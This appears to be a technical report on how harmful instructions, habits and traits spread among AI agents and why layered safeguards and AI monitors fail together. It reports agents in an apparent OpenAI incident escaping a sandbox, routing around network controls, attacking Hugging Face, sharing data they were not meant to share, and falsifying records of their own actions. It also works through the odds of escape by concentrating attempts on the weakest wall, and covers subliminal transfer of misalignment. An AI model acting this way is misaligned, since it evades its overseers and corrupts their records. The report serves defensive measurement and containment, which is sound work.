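Suppose the agents in one module copy a harmful instruction into each other's notes, so that the number of copies grows at rate r. A fraction e of the copies leaks out each day, and agents outside copy them at the same rate. An instruction that leaks early has little time to multiply inside and a lot of time to multiply outside, while for one that leaks late it is the reverse. Either way it multiplies by the same total factor, exp(rt), where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Adding up the leaks over t days gives

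outside amount = e × t × exp(rt) × starting amount

The formula holds while e × t is small. With r = 1 per day and e = 0.001, the outside amount reaches the starting amount after about 5.2 days. If e is a thousand times smaller, this takes about 11.4 days. The table compares these times with the time constant for heat exchange between two modules of equal size, at the same rate e in both directions.

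| Leak rate e, per day | With growth: days until the outside amount equals the starting amount | Heat: time constant in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | 11.4 | 500,000 |

Making the wall k times tighter adds roughly ln(k)/r days of delay, where ln is the natural logarithm. Slowing the growth is usually more effective. With e = 0.001, halving r raises the delay from 5.2 to 9.3 days. To get the same delay by tightening the wall alone, an operator would have to make it about a hundred times tighter.

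If operators delete copies faster than agents make them, r is negative and the wall again limits the amount outside. With r = −1 and e = 0.001, the amount outside never exceeds 0.04 percent of the starting amount, and reducing e tenfold reduces that maximum tenfold. An operator should therefore find out whether r is positive before putting much effort into reducing e.

### What epidemics show about weak links

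Epidemiologists have derived the same formula for diseases that travel between cities. Gautreau, Barrat and Barthélemy (2008), in *Global disease spread*, considered cities of N inhabitants, with w people travelling from each city to the next per day and infections growing at rate λ. In the simplest version of their model, the delay Δ between a disease's arrival in one city and its arrival in the next satisfies

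1 = (w/N) × Δ × exp(λΔ)

This is the equation above, with w/N as the leak rate. When they let individual travellers move at random, the average time for a single case to reach a second city came out as

(ln(Nλ/w) − 0.577) / λ

For a city of a million people with 100 travellers a day and a growth rate of 0.2 per day, this is about 35 days. Cutting travel to 10 people a day raises it to 47 days.

Gautreau and colleagues applied the formula to a whole network by adding up the delays along each path and taking the smallest total. They tested this in simulations with the world's 2,400 largest airports. The estimated times were somewhat too long, but the order of arrival was mostly right. They also found that a second, equally good path between two cities shortens the arrival time by only about 10 percent, so closing one of two equally leaky routes delays arrival only slightly.

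Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, turned this into a measure of distance. If a share P of the travellers leaving one place go to another, the effective distance between them is

d = 1 − ln P

A share of 10 percent gives a distance of 3.3, and a share of 0.1 percent gives 7.9, so a link a hundred times weaker is only 2.4 times as long. In a simulated epidemic that started in Hong Kong and spread through 4,069 airports, effective distance accounted for 97 percent of the variation in arrival times, and geographic distance for 34 percent. Arrival time was effective distance divided by speed. Because the speed depended on the disease and the distances on the travel network, one can predict which places a new disease will reach first without knowing how infectious it is. An operator with records of the traffic between services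 might likewise predict where a leak would arrive first without knowing how fast it multiplies.

A later paper, *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016), relates an epidemic's arrival time at a place to the time a random walker needs to reach it. A random walk is a Markov chain, and later authors applied Simon's theorem to Markov chains. So the couplings between modules are still the right thing to measure when something grows, although a large change in a coupling changes the delay only slightly.

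The 2009 swine flu pandemic tested this in practice. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 percent, but *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) estimates that this delayed the disease's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. In the paper's model, even a 90 percent cut would have delayed it by only about two weeks.

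Weakening the links between systems delays spread for longer when growth is slow. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, includes a model of Hong Kong in which cutting all travel by 99 percent delayed the epidemic's peak by up to a year if each case infected 1.1 others, but by at most eight weeks if each infected 1.7. Narrowing some links achieves little while another stays wide open. When each case infected 1.4 others, a 99 percent cut delayed the peak by up to two weeks if it covered only air travel, up to one week if it covered only land or only sea travel, and three months if it covered all three.

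Tight walls can still be useful despite these results. *Controlling Pandemic Flu* found that cutting flights by at least 95 percent would significantly reduce the number of cases worldwide, not just delay them. Bajardi and colleagues explain that an outbreak stays local if each affected place passes it on to fewer than one other place on average. A local outbreak that ends early may not send any cases elsewhere.

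Operators of AI agents can arrange such an ending by shutting down every run on schedule. Suppose a module starts with one copy of a harmful instruction, r is 1 per day, and the operator erases the module after five days. The chance that anything has leaked by then is about 14 percent if e is 0.001, and about 0.015 percent if e is 0.000001. With a fixed deadline, reducing e by a factor of a thousand therefore makes a leak about a thousand times less likely. Defenders of boundaries are right about short runs that leave nothing behind, but their argument is much weaker for agents that run indefinitely.

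### Walls against a search

Heat flows through every wall at once, so the total depends on how well the walls insulate on average. An agent that is looking for a way out can spend all its attempts on the weakest wall. If each independent attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose that a sandbox has 1,000 walls. One of them gives way to 0.1 percent of attempts, and each of the others to one attempt in a million. An agent that spread 5,000 attempts evenly over the walls would have about a 1 percent chance of getting out. If it knew which wall was weakest and made all 5,000 attempts there, its chance would be 99.3 percent. Testing a random sample of the walls would probably miss the weakest one.

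Improving the weakest wall helps in proportion. If an attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, an agent needs ten times as many attempts. But many agents running at once can make those extra attempts quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside assessment of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so 5,000 attempts is less than one per agent.

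The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. A 0.1 percent chance could mean that one attempt in a thousand works by luck, or that the wall has a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw. In the second case, if there is no flaw, all 5,000 attempts fail. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* for the chance that at least one agent in a population starts to misbehave, and warn that shared prompts and common model versions can make such failures cluster.

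OpenAI reports that on July 9 one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and that a second agent did the same independently later that night. This suggests a lasting flaw more than luck. Fixing such a flaw stops every agent that relies on it, but until then any sufficiently capable agent can get through, so an operator who sees one escape should assume that other agents can repeat it.

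### Leaks stored by training

Closing a leak doesn't remove habits that training has already reinforced, as the rebuilt package service at OpenAI illustrated. A leak that lasts a few days can therefore affect every later run of the model, including runs in sandboxes that have never leaked.

In this kind of learning, the probability of a behaviour also grows. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.1. If the behaviour starts at 1 in 10,000, it reaches even odds after about 97 rounds. If it starts at 1 in 10 million, it takes about 169 rounds. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start delays it by only 72 rounds, much as making the wall a thousand times tighter delayed the copied instruction by only six days.

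Tight containment can still prevent the behaviour altogether, because training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. If the behaviour has a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring in each run, and training consists of a million runs, there is about a 90 percent chance it never occurs. Raising the chance to 1 in 10,000 would give training about a hundred examples to reinforce.

OpenAI looked for this effect in one of the training runs for the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training. But more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't meant to share, became much more common, so a monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have shown almost no change. OpenAI believes that the behaviour came from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the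 model that working with others is useful. Some agents then left notes in shared systems for their own later use, and agents that found the notes inferred that other agents were present.

The study was retrospective and had no matching training run in a sealed environment, so it doesn't establish how much the open leaks contributed. To measure that, a developer could take copies of a model saved before and after a leak, run both in identical clean sandboxes, and compare how often they look for a way out. OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds at which it will intervene during training.

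### The network between agents

How far a leak spreads also depends on which agents read what others write. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026, provides unusually large-scale data on this. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the forum's first 12 days. These came from 15,083 accounts, about 1 percent of the 1.5 million sign-ups Moltbook had reported by February 2. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

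Price and colleagues linked any two accounts that had posted in the same section of the forum Moltbook. The 10,191 accounts that had posted formed about 32 million links, or roughly 62 percent of all possible pairs, mostly because so many had posted in one general section. The researchers then left out every section with more than 100 members. The 804 accounts that still had links fell into 99 communities, with a Newman's Q of 0.90. Small groups of agents were therefore almost separate, but a single shared section joined most of the population.

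Comments are better evidence of contact between two agents than posting in the same section, since agents can share a section without reading each other's posts. Only about 1 percent of the links between commenters and the authors they replied to ran in both directions. Most attention went to a few accounts that seldom responded. In such a network, a popular account can reach a large audience in one step, but its posts spread further only if those readers have readers of their own. Most accounts were also active too briefly to pass much on, with a median of two and a half minutes between their first and last recorded actions.

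Moltbook may be a poor guide to agents at work. Its checks on accounts were weak, so some of the apparent agents may have been people. Borrowing estimates from human networks is also risky. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that Moltbook resembles human networks in its overall scaling but has a markedly different internal organisation.

### How readily agents pass things on

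Contact leads to growth only if agents act on what they receive and pass it on. Epidemiologists summarise this in the reproduction number R, the average number of others that each affected individual goes on to affect. For a population of similar agents, Wu and colleagues write it as

R = d × q

Here d is the number of agents that an affected agent passes its work to before someone corrects or stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through the whole population. If R is below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. That is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

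Wu and colleagues estimated how susceptible agents are by testing four model setups on 20 scenarios each. During ordinary tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in at most one of the 20 scenarios. When the researchers presented half-finished unsafe work as the agents' own history and told them to continue, the agents carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 percent of scenarios, depending on the setup. Directly asking for the same action worked less often, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

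If these percentages were values of q, R would exceed 1 once an affected agent passed its work to three others, even in the most resistant setup. But they probably overstate q for ordinary messages, which should influence an agent less than what looks like its own earlier work. The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves and did not test whether agents would pass it on. Their results show that an agent's good behaviour when it works alone is weak evidence of how it will behave after contact with a misbehaving agent.

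Weak links between pairs of agents can also add up to a high R. If each of n agents influences every other with strength c, the total influence is multiplied by (n − 1)c each round. With c = 0.2, six agents bring this factor to 1. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied how preferences spread among three agents that evaluate each other's work. It measured strengths between 0.14 and 0.30 and reported a growth factor of 1.39 when all three were connected.

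That factor overstates the danger. Links of at most 0.30 between three agents can't produce a factor above about 0.6 by themselves. One would expect a value of 1.39 if each agent also kept its own preference at full strength from round to round, but on that assumption any positive link, however weak, gives a factor above 1. Evaluators that flipped a coin produced an average strength of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for real evaluators, so much of the measured influence may be noise.

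An average can hide large differences in how many others each agent infects. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that 43 percent of the agents infected by time step 30 infected no one else, while the most infectious 20 percent caused 62 percent of the spread. Many single leaks would therefore die out, which could give an operator false confidence. If each leak had a 43 percent chance of going no further, the chance that five separate leaks would all stop there would be only 1.5 percent. The unevenness also helps defenders, because screening what the most widely read agents share would prevent a disproportionate amount of spread.

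METR's data show that agents joined the message board OpenAI's agents used in July very quickly at first. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message, which is between five and six doublings. The next four or five doublings, to roughly 1,200 agents, took several days, and part of that increase came from new agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. Agents could also discover the board on their own while probing the package service, so the early growth can't be read as a reproduction number. Investigators would need to know whether agents joined faster when more of them were already there.

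The same board spread some behaviours far more widely than others. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90 percent soon joined the attack. But only about 7 percent of the agents in METR's set of transcripts used a technique from the board to falsify records of their own actions. The coupling between agents therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the task.

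### Beliefs that need several sources

Some things spread only when several contacts support them. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a language-model agent's chance of adopting a belief follows an S-shaped curve as social support increases, so weak support has little effect and stronger support has a disproportionately large one. Suppose each agent in a module has ten sources, only one of them outside the module, and adopts a belief only if at least three of the ten hold it. A belief held only outside the module can then never enter, so the weak link is safer than it would be for heat. Real agents have no such sharp threshold, so a belief may still cross occasionally.

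In the same experiments, a belief was harder to dislodge once a population held it than it was to prevent. Narrowing the link again may therefore not undo the spread. Effective distance does not work well here either. *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks* (2014) found that the pattern of spread depends strongly on the threshold, whereas Brockmann and Helbing's distances hardly depend on the properties of the disease.

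Changing the language model behind a group of agents can also change whether anything spreads among them. In the simulated crowds of *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), alarm spread outwards from its source, then levelled off with part of the crowd still alarmed. Whether it spread at all depended on the agents' assigned personalities. One model identified the signs of alarm correctly but responded too uniformly across personalities for the alarm to keep spreading. An operator who replaces the model should therefore measure the spread again, even if every connection between the agents stays the same.

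### Finding out which kind of spread applies

The heat example still works for things that agents can use up or move but not copy, such as money and computing time. It gives a poor estimate for instructions, passwords and habits. Most deployments contain both kinds, so an operator has to test them separately.

An operator can learn how something spreads, as well as how far, by using a harmless marker that agents may copy, such as an instruction to sign notes with an unusual phrase. The operator times how long the marker takes to reach another module, makes the link between the modules ten times narrower, clears away everything the first trial left behind, and times it again.

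| Effect of making the link ten times narrower | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The phrase takes about ten times as long to arrive | It leaks at a steady rate without multiplying |
| It arrives later by a fixed time, about 2.3/r | It multiplies inside the first module |
| It arrives about as soon as before | It uses another route |
| It no longer arrives | Agents need several sources before they adopt it |

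The last result could also mean that the trial was too short, so the operator should extend it before relying on the wall. A trial in which the phrase helps agents finish their task is a better test of whether they look for other routes.

The operator can estimate R from the same records by counting how many agents each carrier passes the phrase to. Uneven spread makes this harder. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes the unevenness by a number k, which is small when a few agents do most of the spreading. In its statistical model, the variance of the count is

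R + R²/k

Suppose the true R is 0.8. If k is 0.5, the operator needs records of about 200 carriers to be reasonably sure that R is below 1, compared with about 80 if all agents spread the phrase equally readily. A pilot with a dozen agents is far too small to show that R is below 1.

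## Whether separate modules fail independently

Two modules that never affect each other can still fail together, for example because the same engineer made the same mistake in both. Near decomposability does not protect against this, since it concerns only how strongly modules interact. An operator who puts several safeguards around an agent needs to check whether a failure in one can spread to the others and whether something outside them can disable several at once.

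A causal diagram makes the difference between interaction and a common cause precise. In the diagram, an arrow runs from one thing to another if changing the first would change the second. If an arrow runs from safeguard A to safeguard B, the safeguards interact, and the strength of the arrow is their coupling. If no arrow joins them but a third factor, C, has an arrow to each, C is a common cause. In both cases, A and B fail together more often than they would by chance, so records of past failures may not be enough to determine which diagram is right. An experiment can determine this, because breaking A on purpose affects B only if an arrow leads from A to B. For the same reason, disturbing one module and observing the others will miss every common cause.

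Engineers learned this distinction from accidents. Zio (2025) gives the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America as an example of a cascading failure, in which each part that fails puts more load on the rest. His examples of common-cause failures include the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where a single human error damaged several safety systems. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of having backups, and that the nuclear industry led the work on calculating how much of that benefit is lost.

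### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Suppose an agent has to get past two controls, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 attempt out of 10,000. If instead a tenth of each control's failures come from a common cause that disables both, that cause alone produces 10 joint failures in 10,000 attempts. The remaining failures coincide by chance about 0.8 times, for a total of about 11.

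For n controls that each fail with probability p, of which a share β comes from the common cause, the chance that all fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 for safety systems with backups. PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model* describes it as the most basic model of its kind because it assumes that the common cause always disables every component. The table shows how often all controls fail in 10,000 attempts.

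| Number of controls | Independent | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

If two controls each fail in 100 of 10,000 cases and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail in 10.8 cases. A third control hardly helps, because the 10 shared failures remain however many controls are added. Halving the shared failures would bring the total down to 5.9 with only two controls. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers a more extreme example, ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model, sharing a tenth of the failures raises the rate to about 1 in 100.

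After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. Engineers can count the layers on a plan of the system, but they can't learn from it how often the layers fail together. On July 9, for example, the outbound network controls stopped an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the agent then got around them through the package service.

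Several of OpenAI's newer layers are themselves AI models, so how much they add depends on whether different models make the same mistakes.

### Correlated errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, whereas random wrong choices would match 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common.

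Some of this agreement may arise because the official answer to a question is wrong, so that accurate models agree on an answer that is marked as an error. Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but someone who relies on layered safeguards needs to know how often both fail.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

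k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent safeguards would. If all three are fully independent, they fail together an eighth of the time. But if the number of failures is always odd, all three fail together a quarter of the time, and if it is always even, they never all fail together. No test of pairs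 can distinguish these cases. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 percent. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

Using models from different families is an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helped little. They studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens with probability

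p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the modules failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the first term. For 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the joint rate rose slightly. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

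This result may not carry over to safeguards that rarely fail. If two models each err 30 percent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 16.6 to 14.5 percent, and more than half of the joint errors would occur even without correlation. If each errs 1 percent of the time, the same change reduces joint errors from 37 to 27 in 10,000, and nearly all of them come from the correlation. Independence therefore matters more when the individual safeguards are better. But rare failures may have a different correlation from common ones, so operators can't assume these figures apply to their own safeguards.

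### Many products on a few models

Most deployed agents share a more basic common cause of failure, the model they run on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents they examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They warn that an outage, a price rise or a loss of safety in one family could affect many products at once. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 59 percent of the deployed agents it surveyed use more than one model. It attributes this to lower costs, different kinds of input and the difficulty of moving to a new model, so the variety does not show that companies are trying to avoid shared failures.

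Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Much of this research concerns hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. Even when each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have been left out. Not all of this difference is harmful, because accurate firms would also reject the same unsuitable applicants. Peng and Garg, two of Kim's coauthors, have argued elsewhere that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

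An attacker looks for a hidden instruction that gets past every product. Such an instruction is more likely to exist when the products share a base model, although the software around the model differs between products and may still stop it.

### Subliminal learning

A common origin can also make models more receptive to each other's influence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then asked the student 50 questions,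 such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference from numbers the teacher wrote. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn a shift in nearly the same direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, that direction also represents love of the animal. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. In a different model, the same direction generally means something else, so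 the numbers should have less effect.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the common origin matters, using small models whose makers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data. It counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The controls had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

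| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A common origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes a weak channel far more effective. The medians in the table leave out students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than those medians. The advantage of a common origin also depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that started from the same model when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token.

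The effect is fragile in other ways. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. When they tested the wolf-loving student without the instruction it had seen in training, the figure was only 12.9 percent. They also got the effect only when they trained a small adapter, not when they let training change all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise found that transfer is usually absent when all the weights can change freely, and that restricting the change strengthens transfer. But Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer in a small model while changing all its weights, so training all the weights is not a reliable defence.

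*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment, and not only a favourite animal, can pass from teacher to student this way, even when the student writes the training text itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student's preferences for things similar to the teacher's favourite also rise, and that one of these often rises more than the teacher's own trait. Someone who tests a student only for the trait they are worried about may therefore underestimate what has passed.

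Subliminal learning requires an arrow from A to B in the causal diagram, because the student has to train on the teacher's output. Their common origin, C, makes that arrow stronger. A filter that checks the meaning of the data finds only numbers, so the arrow is easy to overlook. But those numbers can carry far more information than is needed to pass on a preference for one animal out of sixteen, which takes four bits. If each of the 10,000 examples contains ten three-digit numbers, together they can carry about a million bits.

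If a company builds a monitor from the same base model as the agent it watches and trains the monitor on that agent's output, the monitor might acquire the trait it is supposed to detect. OpenAI now plans to test the alignment of models that serve as teachers, including those it never releases.

### When uniformity is safer

Combining safety methods that fail in different ways has drawbacks. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making models safe and listed the conditions under which each might fail. The three that fit most easily into current practice were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their failure conditions. The methods that differ most from them, such as building AI that only explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals, would probably produce less capable systems or cost much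 more. Dung and Mai based this comparison on argument rather than experiment and describe it as exploratory.

A more varied group can also perform worse. On two of Kohli's three question sets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, and on the third they were about equal. Chen found that combining models rarely beats using the best one without a good way to tell which model to trust on a given question.

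But those results concern choosing the right answer, where several weaker judges can outvote the best one if the majority decides. If a single alarm is enough to stop an agent, a weak monitor can still help by catching attacks that the strong one misses. Suppose two similar monitors each miss 1 percent of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Out of 10,000 attacks, they would both miss the same 31 or so. An independent second monitor would do equally well even if it missed 31 percent of attacks. Adding a second monitor also causes more false alarms, since either one can stop harmless work.

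Uniform systems are also easier to examine and repair. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models if everyone uses the same ones. Someone who finds a flaw in a shared model has found it in every product that depends on that model, and one update can fix them all. But an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it in all of those products until the update arrives, so this advantage depends on defenders finding flaws first or fixing them quickly.

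A common design can be safer for sandboxes that stand side by side. Suppose a company runs 100 sandboxes, and any design has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets agents out. If all the sandboxes share one design, the chance that any agent can escape is 1 percent, although a flaw would open every sandbox. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is 63 percent. If one escape would be a disaster, the company should use a single, thoroughly tested design for its sandboxes. It should use different designs for the layers around each sandbox, because an agent has to get through all of them.

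### Measuring joint failure

To find out how independent a system's safeguards are, an operator has to run the same attacks against all of them and record how each responds. Ordinary records don't contain this information, because the first safeguard that blocks an attack usually ends it. The operator therefore needs a sealed copy of the system in which blocked attacks can continue to the next safeguard.

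To test whether two controls fail independently, the operator could try 10,000 different attacks on the first and then try only the successful ones on the second. If each control fails 1 percent of the time, about 100 attacks will reach the second. It should let through about one of them if the controls are independent, and about 11 if they share a tenth of their failures. The second control has to judge only about 100 attacks, so the test is practical even if that control is a human reviewer. But to be 95 percent confident that joint failures happen less than once in 10,000 attacks, the operator would need to run about 30,000 attacks without one.

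With three or more controls, the operator should count the cases in which all of them fail, because Chen proved that this number can't be worked out from data on pairs. The attacks also have to differ in kind, because ten thousand versions of one trick test little more than that trick. Some attacks should target whatever the controls share, such as a base model or a source of information.

This test requires the operator to know which actions are dangerous. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for AI monitors that doesn't require this knowledge. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". One claim in each pair must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of joint error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the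 false claim and reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent make mostly errors of this kind, so a low count is not evidence that the models fail independently.

If joint failures are too common, the operator can look for the cause by changing one suspected factor at a time. For example, the operator could replace a monitor with an equally accurate one built on a different base model and repeat the same attacks. If joint failures become rarer, the old monitor's base model was probably part of the cause. The operator should repeat the test whenever a model is upgraded, since one upgrade may change the agent and its monitor in the same way.
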